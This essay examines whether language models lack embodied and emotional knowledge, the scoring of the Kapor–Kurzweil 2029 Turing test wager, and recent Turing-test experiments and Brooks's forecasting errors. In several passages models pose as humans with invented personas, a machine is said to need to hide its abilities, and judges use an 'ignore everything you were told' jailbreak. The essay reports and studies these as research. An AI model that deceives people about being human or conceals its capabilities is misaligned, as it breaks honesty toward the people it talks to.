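The gap in ratings has narrowed in newer models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales such as colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated limit of 0.89 for agreement among people. Larger models generally did better.

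The results were very different when the researchers stopped naming the scales. They gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four categories (sensation and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and word association) and compared the mix for each noun with the mix in people's answers. The best correlation was 0.37, and the human limit was about 0.97. Models gave far more word associations than people and mentioned feelings far less. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best correlation was 0.33 and the human limit was 0.91.

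Some of the first gap may come from translation, because the original participants answered in German. A more likely cause is that companies train chatbots to be informative, which favors answers to "justice" that read like a reference book entry, while a person may think of a teacher who punished the wrong child. The researchers found evidence that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. In Google's Gemma models, they identified internal patterns of activity that tracked sensation, feeling and social life. Strengthening one of these patterns made the model list more properties of that kind.

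This is some of the best recent evidence for Kapor's conclusion, though not for his premise. A judge who asks for first associations might notice that a candidate rarely mentions feelings. But the model evidently learned from its training text which words people connect with feelings, since it can identify them when asked.

### Do pictures, ratings or robots close the gap?

If the gap exists because models lack senses, training on pictures should help with vision in particular. Xu and colleagues found signs that it does. GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people link most closely with sight. The strength of a scale's link to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, and 26% between Google's PaLM and Gemini. In tests by Marjieh and colleagues, however, GPT-4's advantage over the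 other models was about as large for pitch and taste as for colour. GPT-4 differed from its predecessors in many ways that OpenAI never disclosed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of pictures.

Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared a text-only version of Meta's Llama with one that Meta had extended to handle images. They asked both versions questions without pictures. The extended version answered 77.5% correctly and the text-only version 68.0%, and the gap was largest on questions about concrete things. For a larger pair of models, the scores were 85.5% and 78.8%.

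The extended models are also bigger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision. A more serious problem is that when Meta released them in 2024, it said it had added vision without altering the original language model, so that text questions would work as before. If so, vision is an unlikely cause of a nine-point gain on questions without pictures, and some other difference between the versions may be responsible.

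A second approach trains models on more human testimony instead of giving them senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its ratings of how visual each word is had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08), even though it accepts images. They trained it further on people's sensory and movement ratings of 2,358 words, then tested it on 1,572 others by comparing which words the model and people treated as similar. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58.

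The model had no camera or hands, and the extra training contained no ratings of the test words. It must therefore already have had most of the knowledge it needed to rate them, and the training taught it to use that knowledge. Training on similar material in a question-and-answer format helped very little, which suggests that much of what the model had lacked was an understanding of the rating task. A low score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing from text. Smell and taste ratings improved least, perhaps because people rate most words near zero on those scales, which leaves the model little to learn from.

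There is less evidence from action. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid. The agent began with no knowledge of the words and learned them only from the movements a demonstration program made in response. Its internal arrangement of the instructions still came to resemble that of language models such as Llama, with similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1, almost as close as language models are to one another.

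Milano and Nolfi see this as a challenge to the view that grounded knowledge requires direct experience. But the task used only 108 instructions, built from a handful of actions, colours and objects, so any system that learned it would probably place "pick up the blue key" near "pick up the blue ball". The agent also had no weight, and the objects it picked up could not slip.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that training on images, text and video gives a robot useful knowledge of what things are and how they tend to move, but is not enough for reliable control.

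### Knowing about feelings

Kapor thought emotion would be the part of human life most foreign to a computer. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In such a test, a model might read about a woman whose colleague has taken credit for her work, then have to say what she probably feels or what she could do about it. The models, which included ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in the studies that originally validated the tests.

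Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and when the researchers gave them to people, the new tests were about as difficult as the originals. Writing good questions about an emotion such as jealousy is hard without a fair amount of knowledge about it.

A high score doesn't show that a model has feelings, because no answer depends on what the test-taker feels. A cheerful person can correctly say that a widow is grieving, and a very jealous person may misjudge other people's emotions. Damasio's patient Elliot had lost his emotions but still did well on tests of social understanding. After coming up with many sensible ways to handle an awkward situation, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

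Simple text statistics do much worse at predicting where in the body people feel their emotions. *Embodied language of emotions* reports that sighted and blind participants agreed closely on this, with correlations above 0.79. The predictions of a program that counted how often Italian words occur together correlated with their answers at only 0.29 to 0.40. The blind participants had bodies and emotions of their own, so their agreement with the sighted doesn't show that they learned this from text. A modern language model would probably do better than the older program, but the low correlations suggest that this knowledge is harder to find in text than knowledge about colour.

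### The octopus

Some critics would accept these scores and still say that a language model understands nothing. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of this argument in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

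Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually involves something outside language. The octopus receives only expressions, and they argue that it cannot learn this relation from them, however many it collects. Their argument applies the symbol grounding problem to a machine that learns from examples.

The bear example was partly a practical test. Bender and Koller gave the islander's plea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and its replies were useless. Current models answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller can say that these models have only read a great deal about bears, and that the reader supplies the meaning. But they could say the same of any good answer, so the example would no longer work as a test.

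In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. One is a link between words and the senses or movement. Another, which they consider central, is reference, which is what makes an internal state about bears, for example, and not about something else. They argue that a state can refer to something if the right causal history connects it to that thing, and that neither a body nor training on pictures is necessary or sufficient for this.

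They think some language models have such a history, especially those developers have adjusted using people's judgements of their answers. Suppose a model says that bears lay eggs, and a rater marks the answer down because bears don't lay eggs. That correction changes the model. After many corrections, some of the model's internal states have survived because they matched how things are. On this account, the function of those states is to track the world, much as the function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts that pumped well survived.

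The account's weak point is its reliance on raters, who often reward answers that sound confident or flatter them. When they do, the states that please people survive. The account seems most convincing for subjects where raters check the facts.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems that learn from text alone, and they allowed that other kinds of data could supply what the octopus lacks. Most current chatbots have also been trained on human feedback, and many on pictures. Both sides would judge whether a system's words have meaning by how it was trained. Bender and Koller would look for contact with something besides text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would look for corrections that depended on the facts. A higher correlation with human colour ratings wouldn't change either side's view, but it does count against Kapor, because his premise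 was about what a machine could learn, not whether its words have meaning.

### How much of the premise survives

The premise is mostly false if it is about what people can say when asked. Text preserves a good deal about how colours relate to one another and to warmth or ripeness, which words people find pleasant, and what a person is likely to feel in a given situation. Much of this is tacit in the sense that nobody set out to record it.

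The premise is better supported for taste, the sound of instruments and the movements of the body, where models' answers matched people's less closely. But most of those tests used models from 2023, and the large gain from a couple of thousand ratings suggests that the older scores understate what text contains. The premise is strongest for physical skill, since there is no good evidence that a machine can learn from text how hard to grip an egg.

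All the experiments on models compare their answers with people's. If some part of the smell of coffee never affects what anyone says or how they rate it, no experiment of this kind can detect whether a model lacks it. The more important unknown for the wager is how a candidate would do in a long conversation, where it gets no rating scale and has to bring up bodily and emotional life unprompted. The closest experiment so far is free listing, and the models did badly at it.

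## The rules of the 2029 Turing test wager and how close machines are to winning it

In the wager between Kapor and Kurzweil, a machine would have two-hour conversations with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. Most of the Turing tests that researchers have run on language models lasted only a few minutes. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, named the Kurzweil Foundation as the charity that will receive the combined $20,000 if Kurzweil wins. The detailed rules they worked out together matter a good deal, because a machine that does well in a short test could fail this one, and even a flawless machine could fail through bad luck.

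### How a session works

A committee of three organises the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they nominate, fill two seats and choose a third member whose views lie between theirs. If they can't agree on anyone, the Long Now Foundation decides. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.

Each judge exchanges typed messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. Kapor and Kurzweil call this a trial, and a session has at least three trials. The foils and the computer try to seem as human as they can, and any of them may make up a life story. The computer could claim to be a retired bus driver, for example.

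The rules Kurzweil published let him, another committee member or the foundation call a session before 2029 and choose the computer for it. A committee member who calls one has to find the money. Three trials take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils', so paying them $100 an hour would cost $12,600, which any large AI company could easily afford. The foundation can refuse to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

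The judges and foils must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and Kurzweil's examples of enhancement include using an external computer as well as brain implants. This rule sensibly stops a foil from asking a chatbot for lines, and it seems to stop a judge from running the conversation through software that detects AI writing. But a strict reading might now exclude almost everyone who owns a phone. Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change a rule that proves unfair or unworkable, and they may need to change this one.

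### Two tests in one

After the interviews, each judge calls every candidate either human or machine, then ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to pass both a verdict test and a ranking test. It passes the verdict test if at least two of the three judges call it human. For the ranking test, the committee takes each candidate's median rank, the middle one of its three, and the computer's must equal or exceed those of at least two foils.

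A computer can pass the verdict test and still fail the ranking test. Suppose judges A and B call it human, judge C calls it a machine, and they rank the candidates like this:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil one | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil two | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil three | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the three judges believed the computer was human, which is enough to pass the verdict test. But its median rank of 2 beats only foil three, whom two judges found even less convincing, so the computer fails overall. The ranking test protects Kapor against generous judges. If they called all four candidates human, the computer would pass the verdict test but would still have to rank at least as high as two of the human foils.

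### How strict the scoring is

Suppose each judge independently calls the computer human with probability *p*. The computer can convince exactly two judges in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), or convince all three with probability *p*³. Its chance of passing the verdict test is therefore

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who ran a series of Turing tests at the University of California San Diego, measured some realistic values of *p*. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had people chat for five minutes with a single partner and then say whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time. If the wager's judges were equally suspicious, GPT-4 would pass the verdict test 56% of the time and a real person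 75%. The three judges' verdicts probably wouldn't be fully independent, since all three would be talking to the same program, in which case the pass rates would be closer to *p*.

The ranking test is harder. A machine whose conversation judges couldn't tell from an ordinary person's would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places, so it should land in the top two about half the time. Ties improve its chances a little, because the computer only has to equal a foil's median rank.

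The exact figure is easy to work out if the three judges rank at random. Line up the four medians from highest to lowest. The candidates in the top two places always meet the standard. The candidate in third place also meets it when it ties with the one in second, which happens in 2/9 of cases. The candidate in last place meets it when it ties with both of them, which happens in 1/36. The perfect imitator's chance is the average over the four places:

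(2 + 2/9 + 1/36) / 4 = 9/16, or about 56%.

If the judges tend to agree about which candidates seem most human, ties become rarer and the figure drops towards 50%.

A judge who knows that exactly one candidate is a machine will presumably pick the one they ranked last. If all three judges do this, a computer that passes the ranking test will pass the verdict test too, because at most one judge can have ranked it last. A perfect imitator's chance of passing a whole trial is then also 56%, so it would fail nearly half its trials only because some people come across as more human than others.

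That makes it important how many trials the computer has to pass, and Kapor and Kurzweil left this out of the rules. With a 56% chance in each of three trials, a perfect imitator would succeed

- 92% of the time if it had to pass only one;
- 59% of the time if it had to pass two;
- 18% of the time if it had to pass all three.

The wording slightly favors Kurzweil. It defines a pass by the votes of three judges after one set of interviews, and he wins if a computer passes at any point before the end of 2029. Each extra trial would give the machine another chance to pass by luck, and Kapor could reasonably object that a lucky pass isn't what anyone means by "reliably". The committee has to settle the detailed procedure, and if the two men's representatives disagree, the third member's vote may decide it.

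### What happens in a few minutes

Machines have improved quickly at short tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with the best prompt, while people passed in 66%. In that study and the one from 2024, each judge talked to one partner at a time. Spotting a machine is easier when the judge can compare it directly with a person. In some earlier experiments that allowed this comparison, people spotted older language models more than 90% of the time.

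Jones and Bergen used the harder format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; results first released in 2025). A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. In all, 126 psychology students and 158 online workers played about a thousand games, usually with around eight messages each. Some of the models got only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with practical details and recent news. Others also got a persona to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

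Critics could say that five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with a fixed length of fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

| Machine | Minutes | Games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
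| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% |

A judge who guessed at random would be wrong 50% of the time, so judges did worse than guessing against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Judges can only compare a candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and the persona matched that idea better than many real people did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human candidates might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too. The students were better judges than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

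Kapor, arguing from body, emotion and unwritten knowledge, expected questions about human experience to expose the machine, but they were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. Few judges tried either, and those who did may simply have been better at the game. Not knowing an answer was another good clue, and some judges correctly picked the person because they thought an AI would have known it.

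### A longer test in Finnish

In May 2026, two Finnish researchers, Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*), ran a test that was slower and less dependent on a clever prompt. They expected judges to catch the machine, because developers have much less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Each judge wrote a question and received two answers, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. At the researchers' request, the model had written its own instructions, which were to play a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone and sometimes forgets things.

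After 36 games, 17 judges had correctly identified the person, 16 had chosen the machine and three were unsure. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, because the judges did no better than chance. But with so few games, the result is also compatible with judges who can pick the person about two times in three. The researchers had also told the model how long each human answer was so that it could match the length, which removed a possible clue.

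Style fooled the judges most. In 23 answers, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right only twice. They did slightly better than chance when they relied on memories, feelings and personal tastes, which gives Kapor's point about emotion weak support. Signs of a body and physical surroundings didn't help, although judges relied on them only 14 times. A 2025 test among rock climbers, which Segersven ran with another colleague, Ilkka Arminen, may give Kapor more support. There the machine got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

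The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only about five questions because the participants were also busy answering somebody else's. The wager gives a judge two hours with each candidate, so the judge could ask many more.

### Why two hours could be different

In the fifteen-minute test, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the candidate. At that pace, a candidate in the wager would send about 88. Suppose each reply contains a faint clue that multiplies the odds that the candidate is a machine by 1.05. The odds would rise by a factor of about 1.7 after 11 replies and about 73 after 88. A judge who started at even odds would be 63% sure that the candidate was a machine after the short conversation and almost 99% sure after the long one.

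This calculation assumes that the judge reads the clues correctly. A Finnish judge who takes slang as proof of humanity will become more confident in the wrong answer as the hours pass. The evidence on length is mixed. In the five-minute games, judges who took longer did better against Llama 3.1, but in the fifteen-minute games, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found no significant effect of length, in an experiment where people mistook group discussions written by language models for human ones in 39% of cases. These results are weak evidence about two-hour conversations, and Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more as future work.

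They also suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, letting judges practise with feedback, and paying them for accuracy. It isn't clear yet what kind of expertise would help. In 2023 Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but in 2026 neither knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots made a difference.

A well-prepared judge would probably plan the two hours around machine weaknesses that people don't share. The judge would have time to ask a hundred of French's rating questions, and could also try free listing, at which models have done badly. Another option is to invent a game, teach it to the candidate and see whether the candidate makes a beginner's mistakes. Returning after ninety minutes to a detail of the candidate's childhood is an old trick that may no longer work. Even if all 176 messages reached the 300-character limit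 that Jones and Bergen set, the conversation would come to roughly 10,000 words, and current models can take in far more than that at once.

Kurzweil's side can prepare too. He can choose the computer, and its developers could train it on French's questions, slow down its typing and teach it to hide knowledge that most people don't have. The published tests used general-purpose models with at most about a page of instructions, so they probably understate what a team trying to win could achieve. The main uncertainty about the wager is whether that would be enough to fool a trained judge. Against judges like the ones in San Diego, a machine as convincing as GPT-4.5 would be the favourite. The rules don't require expert judges, so the committee's choice of judges may decide the result.

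Two features of the wager make it easier for the machine. First, the candidates type rather than speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a spoken version of the test in English, the best system seemed human in 37.8% of its responses, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. Second, the machine doesn't have to imitate a particular person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages, and tested it on the person's friends and colleagues in chats of up to ten minutes. The judges preferred the machine to a friend imitating that person in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real person over the machine in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. But a judge who could ask about a shared holiday would be very hard to fool, which is why the team banned such questions.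 It therefore helps the machine that the wager's judges and foils are strangers.

### Goostman, and the state of the bet

Nobody appears to have called an official session yet, but both men responded to an early claim of success. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was the first machine to pass the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. Kevin Korb recounts that it fooled 10 of 30 judges after five minutes of questioning.

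The organisers counted this as a pass because Turing had predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool the average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, not the standard for passing. Under the wager's rules, a machine with a one-in-three chance of convincing each judge would pass the verdict test only 26% of the time, even if the judges stopped questioning it after five minutes.

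Kurzweil was not impressed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript of his conversation with the program, did not claim victory, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor replied, "Not at all".

Forecasters nevertheless expect Kurzweil to win. Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and at the end of October 2025 the 525 people who had answered gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Traders were less sure in July 2025, when the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only when the foundation announces a winner, stood at 60%. Both forecasts are about a year old, and developers have released much stronger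 models since.

The 85% is hard to reconcile with the scoring, because even a perfect imitator would have only a 59% chance of passing two trials out of three. A higher figure makes sense if one trial is enough, if Kurzweil gets several sessions, or if judges find the machine more convincing than people, as they did with GPT-4.5. Metaculus users also gave May 2029 as their median date for a machine to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. That implies about a 50% chance with eight months of the bet left, so many of them probably think the wager will be easier to win than that test will be to pass.

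### Would a pass show human-level intelligence?

Under the rules, a pass counts as a demonstration of human-level intelligence. French accepted in 1990 that any machine able to pass would have to be intelligent, but he thought the test was too centred on human beings to measure intelligence in general. He argued this again in *Peeking behind the screen*.

The short tests are a reason to doubt even the part he accepted. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA can do little more than turn a person's sentences back into questions. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the chess and arithmetic questions Turing imagined a judge asking. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*,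 Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

He adds that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out how on their own. That point is weaker now that ChatGPT 5.2 has written its own character for the Finnish test. The character was meant to hesitate, avoid lists and not understand everything too quickly, which are sensible ideas about how people differ from chatbots.

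Another objection is that the first machines to pass will have been designed to pass. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that success would then be poor evidence of intelligence, because the designers would have aimed at the test rather than the ability it is meant to measure. The objection applies to Eugene Goostman but not to GPT-4.5, since OpenAI built GPT-4.5 for general use and Jones and Bergen only had to give it a persona. It would apply again if Kurzweil entered a machine trained for months on French's questions.

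A longer test makes a pass more informative. A program can get through five minutes of small talk with evasions and a few jokes, but over two hours a determined judge can explain something new, change the problem and ask for the reasoning. *The Turing Test (draft)*, from a University of Southampton site, imagines a pen pal who turns out, after a lifetime of letters, to be a machine. It argues that it would be arbitrary to decide then that nobody had understood the letters, because we have no better evidence that other people understand us. The wager's test is far shorter than a lifetime, but it is much closer to a serious examination than any of the published experiments.

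Even so, two hours of chat can't show whether a machine could do all the mental work that people do, such as running a project for six months. We would also learn very little from a failure, because a machine that solves research-level mathematics has to hide that ability to pass as an ordinary person, and one careless answer to a hard question could give it away.

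## Brooks's errors of AI prediction, tested on language models

Brooks thinks that most forecasts about AI go wrong for a few recurring reasons, and he described seven in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which he posted on his blog in September 2017. *MIT Technology Review* published a shorter version a month later. He was annoyed by a news story that said robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years and would cut the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from a million to 50,000. Brooks replied that no robots were doing such work in 2017. The country still employs about a million people in these jobs.

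His seven errors are:

1. Over- and underestimating. People expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run.
2. Imagining magic. They assume that a technology they don't understand has no limits.
3. Performance and competence. They see a machine do one task well and credit it with the wider ability of a person who could do that task.
4. Suitcase words. They use a word with many meanings, such as "learning", and mix the meanings up.
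5. Exponentials. They expect rapid growth to continue at the same rate.
6. Hollywood scenarios. They picture one startling machine arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, which Brooks thinks lies behind much of the fear of AI.
7. Speed of deployment. They think that a new invention will spread almost as soon as it works.

Hardly any of Brooks's list of errors depends on his theory that intelligence needs a body. Most of it is general advice on forecasting that would apply equally well to nuclear fusion. The error about performance and competence is closest to the theory, because his example is a program that labels pictures of people without knowing what a person is. The errors about exponentials and speed of deployment are especially relevant to robots, but only because hardware is heavy and expensive to replace.

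The published responses were mostly favorable. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) recommended the essay, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, thought four of the errors explained the excitement over language models and humanoid robots. The more critical replies came from readers of Brooks's later posts.

### A law without a date

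The first error Brooks describes is overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run. He takes it from Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future in Palo Alto, and illustrates it with GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to aim its bombs more precisely. It nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s and first used it in a war in 1991. GPS now guides airliners, keeps the electricity grid synchronised and determines which seed farmers plant in each part of a field. Brooks thinks AI is on a similar course. In 2017 he believed that people were overestimating AI again, as they had in the 1960s and the 1980s, but were probably underestimating it in the long run.

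Amara's law sets no length for the short run, so it fits almost any outcome. If a technology disappoints, a believer can say its long run hasn't started yet. In his 2018 interview with Econlib, Brooks said people were underestimating indoor farming, which he expected to help transform the food supply over the next fifty years. Two of the best-funded American indoor farming companies have since failed. Bowery Farming closed in 2024 and Plenty filed for bankruptcy in 2025. A believer in Amara's law can attribute these failures to early over-excitement and still expect Brooks to be proved right, since his fifty years don't end until 2068.

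Amara's law seems to rule out a technology that beats expectations straight away, but language models did that on some tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7%, but the best model got 50.3%. Brooks could reply that Amara was describing a technology's effects on the world rather than its test scores, and those effects have come more slowly.

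Brooks came closer to a testable claim in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, the essay that opened the series, where he wrote that AI was in a bubble which, if it didn't burst, would "certainly deflate before too long". Nine years later, the bubble, if it is one, is much bigger. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. The bubble may still burst, but "before too long", like Amara's "long run", sets no deadline for judging the prediction.

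In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks says that when researchers survey experts on when human-level AI will arrive, he usually predicts it will take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person does. If that person says fifty years, Brooks says five hundred or a thousand. His estimate doesn't come from the seven errors, none of which gives a date. He supports it with an analogy, but admits that he started with the belief and found the analogy afterwards.

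### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks illustrates the error of imagining magic with a time machine that brings Isaac Newton to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, where someone hands him an iPhone. Newton watches a film of the English countryside, hears church music he knows and reads his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Although he worked out how a prism splits white light, he couldn't explain the phone, so he wouldn't know its limits. He might hope that it could turn lead into gold, or assume that it would work forever, as a prism does, because he has never heard of a battery.

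Brooks says he often encounters the same mistake when he debates artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines that operate independently in the world much as living beings do. This mistake is why he complained about Bostrom and Harris. He calls arguments like theirs faith-based because nobody can ever refute them. He is right to reject them, because there is nothing to discuss if someone answers every proposed limit by saying the machine will be clever enough to get around it.

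But many claims about AI name a specific ability. If someone told Newton that the phone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in under a second, he could check this with pen and paper, without knowing what a transistor is. Similarly, Brooks's objection to magic doesn't help in judging a prediction that a language model will find an unknown security flaw in a popular web browser by next year. Judging that prediction requires looking at how well current models find flaws and how quickly they are improving.

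Newton's ignorance could also lead him to expect too little, since he wouldn't guess from the glowing screen that he could talk to someone in Australia. So when we don't understand a technology, we should be less certain about both what it can do and what it can't. Brooks seems to recognise the danger, as he quotes Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and says he should probably be wary of it himself.

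Brooks now says that people make this error about language models. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he says that people are so enthralled by the models' fluent language that they forget the models work by predicting likely next words. But he has also written, in a passage Wladawsky-Berger quotes, that "we do not really understand why they are able to do what they do". Both statements can be true, because engineers know how they trained a network but not much about what it learned. But then Brooks can't work out the network's limits just from how they trained it.

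### Six questions about a Frisbee

Brooks introduces performance and competence with a stranger on the street. If she gives us sensible directions, we assume that she can also tell us how to pay for the bus. This usually works because people who can do the one can generally do the other. He then turns to a photo of people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can describe the photo can presumably also answer these questions:

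- What shape is a Frisbee?
- Roughly how far can a person throw one?
- Can a person eat one?
- Roughly how many people play at once?
- Can a three-month-old baby play?
- Is today's weather suitable for playing?

Brooks wrote in 2017 that a program that could label the photo had "no chance" of answering questions, because all it could do was label more photos. He was right about such programs, which had learned to match images with captions and could not take a question as input.

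Current models that take both images and text can answer all of these questions, though the first five are general knowledge and a model could answer them without seeing the photo. To answer the question about the weather, it has to look at the picture and realise that the photo may not be from today. OpenAI documented this kind of ability in March 2023, when it showed GPT-4 a photo of a man ironing clothes on a board attached to the back of a taxi and asked what was unusual. The model answered correctly, which took some knowledge of where people normally iron. A harder test called MMMU asks university-level questions about diagrams, charts, medical scans and other images. OpenAI reported a score of 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025, while the human experts who took the test scored between about 76% and 89%.

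Brooks's Frisbee example is out of date, because a single model can now label the photo, answer the questions and write a program to simulate the Frisbee's flight. That makes it safer in one respect to infer one ability from another. But his warning against that inference still holds, because a model that does one task well may still fail at a related task that a person with the same skill could do.

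Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A human researcher who could do that engineering would probably know better what counts as a convincing finding.

The second is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored even 1%. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with its standard software for connecting models to the puzzles. The same model scored 99.9% with different software that used features designed by OpenAI. The weakness was real, but it shrank quickly, and how much remains depends on the software around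 the model.

The third involves robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was surprisingly good. For a while Astra also had the top score on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. But it has to stop for several seconds to work out each movement, which a person who could paint that well wouldn't need to do. This makes it far too slow for most jobs.

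In March 2023, Brooks wrote that connecting a robot to a GPT model would be bad because the combination would be "only ungrounded symbols" (quoted in New Savanna, 2023). The Astra result challenges this claim. Google had already tried something similar in 2022, using a language model to break jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps. Astra goes further and sets the exact positions of the gripper. Brooks could point out that Astra also learned from images, so it isn't limited to words. But it is still a general model that nobody built around a robot's body, and it can make an arm do useful things.

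### What sounds like an answer

In his January 2026 review, Brooks says that a language model "gives something that sounds like an answer" rather than answering the question. He made an earlier version of this remark in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Futurism. In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he calls the models "bullshitters", a term the interviewer borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't have to think he knows the truth.

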